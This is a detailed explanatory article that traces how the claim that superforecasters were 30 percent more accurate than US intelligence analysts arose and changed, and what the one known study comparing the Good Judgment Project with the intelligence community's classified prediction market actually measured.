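# The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent

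## The claim and where it came from

Superforecasters are amateurs who made unusually accurate predictions about world politics in a forecasting tournament that the US government funded between 2011 and 2015. Writers on forecasting often repeat the result that superforecasters using public information were 30 percent more accurate than professional US intelligence analysts who could read classified material. A newspaper columnist first published the figure in November 2013. It has since appeared in radio reports, a bestselling book, encyclopaedia entries and academic papers, but its wording has changed. The more accurate group is sometimes a small elite of amateurs and sometimes a whole research project, and it is compared with "analysts", the CIA or a prediction market on a classified network. Because these are different comparisons, evidence for one may not support another.

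### The tournament and the classified market

The tournament was part of a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the programme to find better ways of collecting and combining many people's probability estimates. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), five research teams received the same questions, used whatever methods they liked, and had to submit forecasts at 9 a.m. eastern time every day from September 2011 to June 2015. IARPA posed nearly 500 questions, most of them looking more than a month and less than a year ahead. One asked whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, and another asked whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014.

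The Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. More than 20,000 volunteers forecast for it over the four years. IARPA had hoped teams would beat the unweighted average of the crowd by 20 percent in the first year and by 50 percent in the fourth. According to *Edge Master Class 2015*, the transcript of a seminar Tetlock gave for the website Edge, GJP passed the fourth-year target in the first year (Tetlock 2015). After two years IARPA dropped the other teams.

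GJP also ran experiments inside the tournament. Mellers et al. (2014) describe how the team randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test training, teamwork and "tracking", which meant putting the best performers together. For tracking, GJP took roughly the top 2 percent of its volunteers for accuracy each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, cautions against reading the label as the discovery of a distinct kind of person, because there will always be a top 2 percent. The skill does seem to last, since about 70 percent of one year's superforecasters kept the status the next year, far more than luck would produce.

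In 2010, IARPA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a forecasting platform for intelligence personnel, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a mature system. Its funding ran out in 2020. One official interviewed for the paper guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited the market. Its prices were secondary to the written assessments that analysts produce for policymakers, so beating the market does not show that a forecaster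 has beaten those assessments.

In a prediction market, people trade shares in outcomes. A share might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it sells for 60 cents, the price implies about a 60 percent chance of a test. In a prediction poll, which is simpler, people state their probabilities and a formula combines them. Even a plain average can be remarkably accurate. NHPR's *So You Think You're Smarter Than A CIA Agent* (2014) retells the standard example, in which about 800 people at a fair in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox. Most of the guesses were poor, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. GJP used both markets and polls. At Edge, Tetlock said that its ordinary teams and its markets had performed about equally well, and that the superforecaster teams had done much better than both.

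### What "30 percent better" measures

ACE graded forecasts by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question this is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. In the spring of 2014 GJP's volunteers had a question on whether Russian armed forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv by 10 May. A forecaster who answers 30 percent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the troops stay out and 0.7² = 0.49 if they go in. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and anyone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 every time. (The tournament's version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together. That doubles every score and leaves percentage comparisons as they were.)

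Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really think, and Tetlock gave this as the purpose of the rule. The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), stays however good the forecaster is. On a question with a real chance of 30 percent, even a perfect judge should expect to score 0.21.

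"30 percent better" means a Brier score 30 percent lower, not 30 percent more correct calls. Daniel Kokotajlo reads Tetlock's percentages this way in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that troops will invade Kharkiv, another gives 25 percent, and the troops stay out, their scores are 0.09 and 0.0625. The second forecaster is 31 percent better, though both rightly thought an invasion unlikely.

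A single bad forecast can also produce the same margin. If two forecasters answer ten questions, they might agree on nine and score 0.09 on each. On the tenth, one leans the wrong way and scores 0.49, while the other scores 0.09 again. Their averages are 0.13 and 0.09, a gap of 31 percent. The percentage alone doesn't show whether one side was consistently a little better or the other made one or two large misses.

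A percentage means little unless the reader knows which group GJP was compared with, and there were several. Tetlock and Gardner report that GJP beat an official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30 to 70 percent. They list the professional analysts as a further comparison, separate from the control group, a distinction that is easy to miss when all the percentages appear in one paragraph.

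### The column of November 2013

The 30 percent figure comes from David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. He was writing about the National Security Agency in the months after Edward Snowden's leaks, and used the tournament to illustrate his argument that the agency had pursued data with too little judgement. Citing "a participant in the project", he reported that access to highly classified signals intelligence does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. The "top forecasters, drawn from universities and elsewhere", he wrote, had done about 30 percent better than "the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to intercepts and other secret data.

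He did not use the word "superforecaster", mention a prediction market, or say which year or how many questions the figure covered. He also wrote that IARPA had launched GJP, when it was one of the teams competing for IARPA's money. He did not name the participant who supplied the figure, and he cited Tetlock only for a different point, that too much information can overwhelm analysts.

The word "average" is ambiguous. It could mean the average of the analysts' individual scores or the score of their combined forecast, and Ignatius's column does not make clear which. Suppose two analysts put an event at 40 and 80 percent, and it happens. With a squared penalty, where lower is better, they score 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.20. Their averaged forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. Under this rule, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it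 scores better whenever the forecasters disagree. So if Ignatius's source compared a combined forecast from the best amateurs with the typical individual analyst, part of the 30 percent would have come from averaging alone. If the source meant the analysts' combined forecast, the amateurs had a stronger opponent and the result is more impressive.

Five months later the claim reached a much larger audience. NHPR carried a 2 April 2014 report by Alix Spiegel of the national network NPR. Spiegel had visited Elaine Rich, a pharmacist in her sixties in suburban Maryland who ranked in the top 1 percent of GJP's 3,000 forecasters. Rich said her research was usually "just a Google search". She belonged to a team of superforecasters whose predictions, Spiegel wrote, were "reportedly 30 percent better than intelligence officers with access to actual classified information". This version calls the top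 forecasters superforecasters and no longer mentions the average. The headline and a photo caption also name the CIA, although Ignatius's column does not single out that agency and the ICPM was open to personnel from across the intelligence community.

Spiegel included a caution from Jason Matheny, who had helped start the programme on the government side. He told her that the method complemented existing ones, and that public information probably would not be enough for other types of questions.

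### Tetlock's own versions

At Edge in August 2015, a participant, Ludwig Siegele, asked Tetlock how much better tournaments were than prediction markets. Tetlock replied that Ignatius had claimed, from classified sources, that GJP beat "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by "25 or 30 percent". The participants in that market were professional analysts with classified information. "I can talk about this only because he wrote about it", Tetlock added.

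But Ignatius had not written about a market. Tetlock must have got that detail elsewhere, and since he was in a position to know, his description of the losing side is the better one. His answer also treats the result as a comparison of methods, in which a market lost to another way of combining forecasts. He then gave the economists' objection that a market without real money is not a fair test of markets, and he conceded that the tournament had not shown that superforecasters reliably beat deep, liquid markets.

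Tetlock said that the Good Judgment Project (GJP) beat the classified market. In the same sentence, he said the margin was about the same as superforecasters' lead over GJP's own public prediction market. A listener who confuses the two comparisons would believe that superforecasters beat the classified market by 30 percent, which Tetlock did not say.

*Superforecasting* appeared that same year. In the opening chapter, Tetlock and Gardner write that GJP "even outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data". They give no figure there and don't mention a market. Later in the book they give the 30 percent figure and attribute it to Ignatius's reporting. In an endnote, Tetlock goes further and offers "a big reputational bet" that the superforecasters beat the analysts "in each year in which such comparisons were possible". The claim there is about the superforecasters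 specifically, and the comparisons apparently cover more than one year.

In an endnote, Tetlock bet his reputation on the claim instead of citing a source, probably because the results were classified. The bet deserves some weight, since he had a great deal to lose by being wrong and people inside the government could have contradicted him. But readers have nothing to check, because the endnote doesn't give the scores, list the questions, or explain how either side's forecasts were combined.

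### How the wording changed

Some of the changes to the claim came quickly. On the day of Spiegel's report, The Washington Times (2014) repeated it, crediting NPR but leaving out "reportedly", so that the top 1 percent had "30 percent better accuracy than those with classified information". Its reporter kept Matheny's remark about a complement but left out his doubt about other types of questions. Reason's *Crowd Intelligence* also omitted the team and described Rich's own predictions as 30 percent better. Penguin Random House's blurb for Tetlock and Gardner's book said the superforecasters had beaten "the collective judgment" of analysts, which is a stronger claim than beating their average.

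Alexander, reviewing the book in 2016, wrote that the superforecasters "did 30% better than professional CIA analysts working off classified information". In his account, GJP averaged the forecasts of sixty superforecasters, moved the average closer to certainty, a step called extremizing, and sent the result to IARPA. But Tetlock had said at Edge that GJP typically extremized the forecasts of the mass of ordinary volunteers, because doing so did little for superforecasters. Alexander's version combines GJP's elite teams with a statistical method it typically used on the crowd, and readers of his popular blog would have had no reason to separate the two.

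Mellers, Baker and colleagues then repeated the claim in a scholarly paper, *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017). They wrote that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30 percent, and cited a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues at IARPA. Tetlock was a co-author, so the people who knew the data best seemed to confirm the claim. But Goldstein's study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, as a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, confirmed to the consultancy Arb Research in 2022. Arb's review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), had called the usual claim a common misconception.

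Encyclopaedia entries still repeat two of the early wordings, Ignatius's in an article on superforecasters and Spiegel's in one on GJP. Careful academic authors rely on the same short chain of sources. Samotin and colleagues write that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's, which gets both sides of the comparison about right and leaves out the percentage. But their note cites the first 24 pages of *Superforecasting*, where the relevant sentence is the one about professional analysts, which doesn't mention a market.

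A copy of Good Judgment's track record page lists US intelligence analysts under the heading "Superforecasters have beaten all head-to-head competitors". Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, a director and a senior vice president at the company, later acknowledged that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They also wrote that Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in the study. Reason's line about Rich is therefore unsupported.

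Tetlock had seen this happen to his earlier research, which found that the average expert did little better than chance on many political and economic questions, with the worst results on forecasts three to five years out. In *Superforecasting* he complains that constant retelling turned this finding into the message that all expert forecasts are useless.

### What Ignatius's source had seen

The dates make it doubtful that the column drew on early results from Goldstein's study, although the figures are close ("about 30 percent" in the column, 34.7 percent in the study). The study used 139 questions that ran from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20 percent of them, at most 27, had closed when Ignatius published. A participant could have passed on a running score from those questions, but it would have been weak evidence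 for a general finding.

They suggest that Ignatius may instead have had access to forecasts from Year 2 of the tournament, when superforecasters worked on more than 100 questions. This fits the timing better, and it also fits Tetlock's endnote, which refers to "each year" in which a comparison was possible. If so, there were at least two comparisons with similar results, and the one behind the column remains unpublished. Goldstein's figures could then neither confirm nor refute what Ignatius wrote, because they would describe a different year and possibly different winners.

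Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, commented under Arb's review that someone had leaked information about ACE to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied the claim. Intelligence agencies seldom correct newspaper columns about classified programmes, so their silence is weak evidence for the claim. The company's two officers write that they "simply don't know" what the source had seen.

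## What the one known study compared

Only one comparison between the Good Judgment Project (GJP) and the intelligence community's classified prediction market (ICPM) has scores that outsiders can discuss. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, wrote it with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten under the title *Assessing the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's prediction market*. A draft from 2015 circulated among researchers. Mellers and colleagues listed it as under review in 2017, but it was still unpublished in 2023. Its results have mostly reached readers second-hand, through Arb Research's 2022 review and a statement by two officers of the company Good Judgment. Misha Yagudin of Arb searched the literature extensively and found no other study comparing the two.

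### The questions and the scores

Goldstein's team used questions from Year 3 of ACE that also ran on the ICPM. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the two Good Judgment officers, count 139 of them, out of 161 that GJP's forecasters answered that year. Tim Oliver, citing the paper's fifth section in a comment on Arb's review, dates the forecasts from 1 August 2013 to 9 May 2014. Both sides faced the same questions in the same months, so neither could gain from an easier set, a safeguard that many studies of experts and amateurs lack. But Good Judgment does not know which 139 questions were used. Nobody outside the government can therefore recompute even GJP's half of the result, although GJP's forecasts are public.

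The team calculated a Brier score for the current forecast on each day that a question was open. It averaged those scores within each question and then across all the questions.

| Forecasts | How the team combined them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ICPM | Market price | 0.23 |
| GJP, best method | Weighted and extremized poll ("All Surveys Logit") | 0.15 |
| GJP, prediction market | Market price | Roughly 0.21 |
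| GJP, plain average | Unweighted | Notably worse than 0.23 |

GJP's best method scored 34.7 percent lower than the ICPM, and people now cite this figure to support the older "30 percent". The public accounts are vaguer about the other two GJP methods. Arb reported that GJP's market did about as well as the ICPM and that its plain average did notably worse. A year later, Arb's founders, Gavin Leech and Yagudin, wrote in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the think tank IFP, that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10 percent advantage, which was not statistically significant. They did not say which comparison they meant. The natural reading is GJP's market against the ICPM, and taking 10 percent off 0.23 gives the 0.21 in the table.

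Depending on how its forecasts were combined, GJP beat the intelligence community by a wide margin, roughly tied with it, or lost to it.

The size of the winning margin depends on which Brier scale the scores use. On the scale that runs from 0 to 1, the ICPM's 0.23 would be barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent to everything. AI Impacts notes that ACE used the original version, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives that answer 0.5. Goldstein's team was scoring ACE questions and almost certainly kept ACE's scale. The ICPM's score also suggests this, since it would be odd for a market full of professionals to do barely better than guessing for nine months.

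On that scale, a forecaster who always gave the true outcome the same probability *p* would score 2(1 − *p*)². A score of 0.23 therefore corresponds to a *p* of about 66 percent, and a score of 0.15 to about 73 percent. (On the one-sided scale, the figures are 52 and 61 percent.) The 34.7 percent gap thus corresponds to putting six or seven percentage points more probability on the right answer.

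No real forecaster is that steady. Over 139 questions, a difference of 0.08 adds up to about 11 points, and a forecaster who is certain of the wrong answer from the first day to the last loses 2 points on that question. Half a dozen such misses by the ICPM could in principle account for the entire gap. Scores for the individual questions would show whether anything like this happened, but neither Arb nor Good Judgment gives them.

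Arb also points out that averaging Brier scores by day can remove the incentive to forecast honestly when a question might close early. Suppose a question is open for two days, the event can happen only on the first, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 20 percent. If the event happens, the question closes and only the first day's forecast counts. If it doesn't, the forecaster answers zero on the second day and scores perfectly that day, so averaging halves the first day's error. First-day errors therefore count twice as much if the event happens, and the forecaster does best on average by answering 33 percent that day instead of 20.

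GJP's poll forecasters competed under this rule, while traders in both markets competed under a rule without the flaw. The poll forecasters therefore had a reason to learn habits that the study's measure happened to reward. Arb says only that this could have affected the scores, and the effect may well have been small.

### How All Surveys Logit works

The "surveys" in the name are GJP's prediction polls. According to the paper's description, which Arb quotes, the formula starts with the most recent forecasts from a selection of poll participants, so a forecast that someone made in September and has since revised doesn't affect the result in March.

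The formula then weights people by their past accuracy, their expertise and their results on psychological tests. There is good evidence for at least two of these. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of two seasons of tournament data, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy and that people with a good record tended to keep it. A market also weights its participants, but by how much each is willing to stake. According to IFP, the amateurs' weights came from past performance and the analysts' from their confidence at the time.

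The last step is extremizing, which moves the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. The "logit" of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the usual form of the method, one multiplies the crowd's logit by a coefficient *a* greater than 1 and converts the result back into a probability. Multiplying a logarithm by *a* raises the odds to the power *a*, so the new forecast is

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

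If the crowd's forecast is 70 percent and *a* is 2, the formula gives 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. If the event happens, the score on ACE's scale improves from 0.18 to about 0.05. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.98 to about 1.43. The possible loss is more than three times the possible gain, so extremizing improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 77 percent of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. If events that the crowd puts at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, extremizing makes the forecasts worse.

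A crowd's average forecast of 70 percent can justify a higher probability when its members have different information. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84 percent, which is what the formula gives with *a* = 2. If the two had read the same newspaper article instead, 70 percent would have been right. The best coefficient therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. This also makes sense of Tetlock's remark that extremizing did little for superforecasters, who worked in teams and had already shared what they knew.

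GJP's researchers considered this step central to winning. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes the contest as a race to move probabilities towards the correct end of the scale fastest without incurring the steep penalties for overconfidence. GJP's best algorithms were on the correct side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. Extremizing cannot move a forecast across 50 percent, so when the crowd is on the correct side this often, moderate extremizing will usually help.

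### Picking the winner afterwards

Goldstein's team compared the ICPM with whichever GJP method had been most accurate on these questions, which the team could identify only after the results were in. Arb puts the number of GJP candidates at twenty, while the ICPM had only one entry. If twenty methods were equally good, one would still come first by luck, and its score would make it look better than it was.

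The authors replied that several other GJP methods came within 2 percent of the winner, which deals with most of the problem. A method 2 percent worse than All Surveys Logit would have scored about 0.153, still some 33 percent below the ICPM. The methods also drew on many of the same people's forecasts, so their scores would have tended to move together, leaving smaller differences due to luck. Choosing the best of the leading group probably added a point or two to the 34.7 percent and cannot have produced most of it.

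The paper calls the coefficient "optimized", but it is unclear which questions GJP used to tune it. If GJP used questions from earlier years, Year 3 was a fair test. If it used the same 139 questions, every method that shared the coefficient would look too good, and the runners-up's close scores would not remove the doubt.

### Who the forecasters were

In Arb's review, published on 6 March 2022, Leech and Yagudin argued that people had misread the study, which compared a polling formula with a market. But their first version mistakenly described the winning side as "superforecasters".

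Oliver objected the next day. All Surveys Logit used the forecasts of thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters in GJP's polls. The study had shown that this mixed group beat the ICPM, but it had not tested the superforecasters separately.

Yagudin first defended the wording. Mellers and colleagues had described the study the same way in 2017, and since the term came from their own research, Yagudin took them to be the better authority. Good Judgment's website also cited the study on a page about superforecasters and the ICPM. It was reasonable to trust these sources, but they were wrong. (Oliver wondered whether the 2017 sentence was a simple slip.)

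Yagudin also argued that All Surveys Logit had to be at "superforecaster level or above", because it was the best of a flexible set of methods that could have included a pool of superforecasters alone. That would follow only if such a pool had been among the methods tested. On 8 March Arb changed its text to credit "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method" and asked the company whether such a pool had been tested. On 14 March Arb reported the company's reply that there had been no such pool, and added that it now knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the ICPM.

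The superforecasters were still part of the winning side, possibly a large part. Samotin and colleagues describe GJP's algorithm as identifying them and giving their predictions more weight. The published scores don't show how much of the final forecast came from these few dozen people and how much came from the thousands of others.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect check. In Year 4 GJP opened a prediction market for superforecasters only, and the company's chief data scientist at the time compared it with All Surveys Logit on the same questions. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy. If the same had held a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM by about the same 34.7 percent. The guess is sensible, and the two officers present it as the closest anyone can get with the available data. But it assumes that a result from one year's questions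 applies to another's, and the lack of a significant difference may only mean that there were too few questions to detect one.

It is less clear who was on the other side. Samotin and colleagues report lifetime totals for the ICPM that work out to about 44 forecasts per person over ten years. Christian Ruhl, commenting under Arb's review, doubted that the market's prices reflected expert opinion at all. Analysts tend to specialise, while the questions ranged widely, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, so they may have kept to their subjects, but some may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

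The two sides were also not entirely separate populations. Marc Koehler, one of the two Good Judgment officers, is a former Foreign Service officer who had worked in the White House Situation Room and the Pentagon. According to the podcast NonProphets (2019), he was at one time the top forecaster on both the ICPM and GJP's superforecaster market. The superforecaster market did not exist until Year 4, so he topped both after the period that Goldstein's team studied. The number of people who forecast for both sides in Year 3 is unknown.

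## Whether better forecasters or a better method explain the gap

In Goldstein's study, GJP's volunteers stated probabilities that a formula combined, while intelligence personnel traded in a prediction market. The 34.7 percent gap could therefore come from better forecasters, a better way of combining forecasts, or both. Arb argued that the method was partly responsible. Its case depends on the score of GJP's own prediction market, which most retellings leave out.

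### Arb's argument

GJP's market scored roughly 0.21 and the ICPM scored 0.23. Because both groups were trading, Arb inferred from the similar scores that the amateurs and the professionals were about equally good. The All Surveys Logit formula scored 0.15, far better than GJP's market, although Yagudin thought the two drew on "more or less the same pool of people". If so, the formula produced the improvement, and it might have improved the analysts' score by about as much if IARPA had polled them instead of asking them to trade.

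The ICPM and All Surveys Logit scores differ by 0.08. About 0.02 of that is the difference between the two markets, and about 0.06 is the difference between GJP's market and its formula. If GJP's market and formula really drew on the same people, the method accounts for about three quarters of the gap. The same proportional improvement would have lowered the ICPM's score from 0.23 to about 0.16, leaving GJP with a lead of around 9 percent. Arb claimed only that the gap was "partly due" to the aggregation technique.

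Tetlock's remark at Edge fits the argument, since he gave about the same margin for GJP's lead over the classified market and for superforecasters' lead over GJP's public market. If GJP and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the two markets must have been as well. That assumption is reasonable, because Tetlock told the same seminar that extremizing often makes a large group of ordinary forecasters almost as accurate as superforecasters. But he spoke in 2015, when Goldstein's draft already existed, and he may have been describing the same data.

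The weak point in this comparison is the "same pool of people". Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who worked on GJP, explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that the project removed superforecasters from its main experiment at the end of each season and had them work separately. In Year 3 they had no market of their own, but All Surveys Logit used their poll forecasts. GJP's best few dozen people therefore contributed to the formula and probably not to the market, so some of the 0.06 is due to them.

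### Markets against polls with similar people

GJP's own experiments avoid this problem. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than 2,400 people whom GJP randomly assigned to trade in a prediction market or to answer a poll, either alone or in a team of up to 15. They forecast 261 events over two seasons, and none of them were superforecasters. Random assignment makes the groups about equally able on average, so a large difference in accuracy between them should come from the method.

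In both seasons, the market beat the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Goldstein's team found the same order, with the formula first, the market second and the simple average last.

Atanasov reported a smaller margin in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, where he wrote that polls had reduced errors by 10 to 20 percent. In Goldstein's study, All Surveys Logit beat GJP's market by about 29 percent. If "errors" means Brier scores, and if analysts had gained as much from switching from a market to polls, the ICPM's 0.23 would have fallen to between 0.21 and 0.18, closing roughly 30 to 60 percent of the gap with GJP. Some of that gain would come from teamwork, because the polls that beat the market were the team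 polls.

Atanasov argues that the market is weaker because traders have to judge when they know more than others and bet accordingly. People are bad at this. Poll forecasters who rated themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. A formula can ignore self-confidence and use a person's record instead, which became informative after about twenty questions. A market also gives more influence to people who have been right, because they accumulate money, but each trader still decides how much to stake.

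*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same people. In Year 3, the year that Goldstein's team studied, 535 volunteers traded on GJP's market. Each time they placed an order, they also had to state their own probability estimate. This gave the researchers a market price and a poll from the same people with the same information. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no questions, open for 102 days on average.

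| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated probabilities, plain average | 0.283 |
| Keeping only the most recent 20 percent | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremizing | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the full formula | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping stale forecasts and relying more on forecasters with good records. Extremizing, which GJP's researchers had considered central to winning the tournament, added only 0.007. The researchers had chosen the formula's settings using an earlier year's data. If GJP did the same for All Surveys Logit, that method's result did not benefit from tuning on the test questions.

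The full formula beat the market price by 7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 12 percent, which does not match its scores.) The reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.023 either way, so the true result could be anything from a slight loss to a lead of about 18 percent. These results are compatible with most of Atanasov's range but hard to reconcile with a formula that improves on a market by 29 percent without better forecasters.

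Averaging the price with the formula improved on the price by the same amount, but more consistently across questions, and that gain was significant. The stated probabilities therefore contained information missing from the market price. But people could see the market's prices when they stated their probabilities, and they would not have that help in a poll run without a market.

Prediction markets are sometimes more accurate than surveys. *Predicting replicability* (2021) analysed projects in which people forecast whether 103 scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The markets were right about 73 percent of the findings and the surveys about 66 percent. GJP's market was also more accurate than its polls until the researchers weighted the poll answers, so simply asking analysts for probabilities would probably not have been enough.

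### Whether the formula would work on analysts

All Surveys Logit needed information about the people whose forecasts it combined. GJP's volunteers had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests, and many of them had long records of scored forecasts. The average ICPM participant made about 44 forecasts in ten years, and several of those could have been on one question. Many analysts would therefore have lacked the roughly twenty resolved questions that Atanasov found useful. Without them, the formula could not have distinguished good analysts from bad ones. Weights for past accuracy improved the score by 0.032 in the experiment by Dana and colleagues.

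Extremizing might also have worked less well for analysts, because people who read the same classified reports have more information in common than scattered volunteers do. This matters less if extremizing adds as little as it did for Dana and colleagues. Dropping old forecasts, which gained 0.034, would have required no records or tests.

GJP had also spent years improving its polls. Yagudin quotes Mellers and Tetlock, who wrote in 2019 that "it proved stubbornly hard to improve prediction markets", while new techniques kept improving polls. A first attempt at polling analysts would have drawn on little of this experience. The formula might have helped analysts a good deal, but the estimate of 30 to 60 percent of the gap assumes that it would have worked as well for them as for GJP's volunteers.

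### Good Judgment's reply

The best evidence that the forecasters mattered comes from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who report no significant difference in Year 4 between the superforecasters' own market and All Surveys Logit.

If the two had also been level in Year 3, a superforecaster market would have scored about 0.15, compared with about 0.21 for GJP's ordinary market. Since both are markets, the improvement would have come from the traders. Superforecasters could then have beaten the ICPM by a third using a market, as the analysts did, without a formula. Tetlock's remark that superforecasters were 25 or 30 percent ahead of GJP's own market also supports this.

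This is a serious objection to the view that the method explains the whole gap. It is compatible with Arb's narrower claim, because an aggregation formula and a selected group may be two ways of getting the same improvement. The formula gives more weight to the good forecasters in a crowd, and selecting superforecasters has already singled them out. The two officers make a related point when they call their result intuitive, on the grounds that aggregation algorithms generally do little for superforecasters. If the two overlap this much, there is no single correct way to divide the 34.7 percent between people and method.

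The comparison with the ICPM is still indirect because it combines results from two years with different questions, and the type of question affects how well markets do. Dana and colleagues found that stated beliefs were more accurate than prices when a question was months from closing, while prices were more accurate just before it closed. A year with more short questions would have made the superforecaster market look better, and All Surveys Logit's lead over the ICPM came from a year with a different mix of questions.

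The Year 4 comparison may also have missed a real difference, since even in the experiment with 113 questions, a gap smaller than about 10 percent would not have been statistically significant. Good Judgment doesn't report the scores or the number of questions for Year 4, so the superforecaster market may have been somewhat better or worse than the formula. But it would have had to be much worse than the formula to score worse than the ICPM, so the comparison still has some value.

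### Thin trading, pay, secrecy and scoring

In a comment under Arb's review, Oliver pointed out that Goldstein's paper offers several explanations for GJP's lead, including the algorithms, pay, and how people treat secret information, and asked whether anyone had separated their effects. Yagudin replied that "likely partly" was probably as much as the existing research could support, and nobody has separated the effects since.

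Some of them would make the analysts' market worse, and others would improve GJP's polls. Their effects could also cancel out. The near tie between the two markets may mean that analysts were no better than amateurs, or that they were better but traded under worse conditions.

Thin trading would have hurt the ICPM, because a price reflects what people know only if they trade on it. GJP's 535 volunteers placed 46,168 orders in one year, while the ICPM averaged about 19,000 forecasts a year over its lifetime. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which random trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders. Real money doesn't remove the problem. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the exchange Kalshi forecast the 2024 presidential race well but did worse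 on House districts, where trading was light.

A classified market can't fix thin trading by recruiting more traders, because only people with clearances may join. Christian Ruhl's white paper recommended automated market makers, programs that always offer a price so that a trader needs no partner. Arb says that the ICPM and the GJP market in Goldstein's study both used one. (The market that Dana and colleagues studied did not, so it may have been a different GJP market.) A market maker lets analysts trade at any time, but the price still won't reflect news that no analyst has traded on. To the extent that thin trading explains the gap, the analysts knew more than their market's score suggests.

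Pay would have favoured GJP. Volunteers in the experiment by Dana and colleagues received a $250 gift card if they forecast at least 25 events, regardless of their accuracy, and Tetlock said that superforecasters received the same as everyone else. Analysts traded for points alongside their jobs. But GJP's market traders also received gift cards and did only slightly better than the ICPM, so pay can't explain much of the gap unless the analysts had some advantage that offset it.

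Cash stakes might have helped both markets. Arb's notes cite one study in which real-money markets beat play-money ones outside sports, and two others that found no clear difference in sports. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* later compared superforecasters with Polymarket, a large real-money market, on central banks' interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters' average daily score was 0.135, 15 percent better than Polymarket's 0.159. Good Judgment ran this test itself on a narrow subject, and it again compares different people using different methods.

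Secrecy may have affected the analysts' judgement. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy decisions. People gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also rated government documents more highly when these were supposedly secret, and thought better of decisions that other people had based on secret information.

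Analysts with the same habit would neglect useful public news, which would worsen the ICPM's score and leave GJP's unchanged. A formula would not easily correct a mistake that most analysts shared, and extremizing could make it worse. But the experiments measured how people rate information, and secret information is sometimes better. The near tie between the markets could mean that secret information was of little use on these questions, or that it helped but analysts lost the benefit by trusting it too much.

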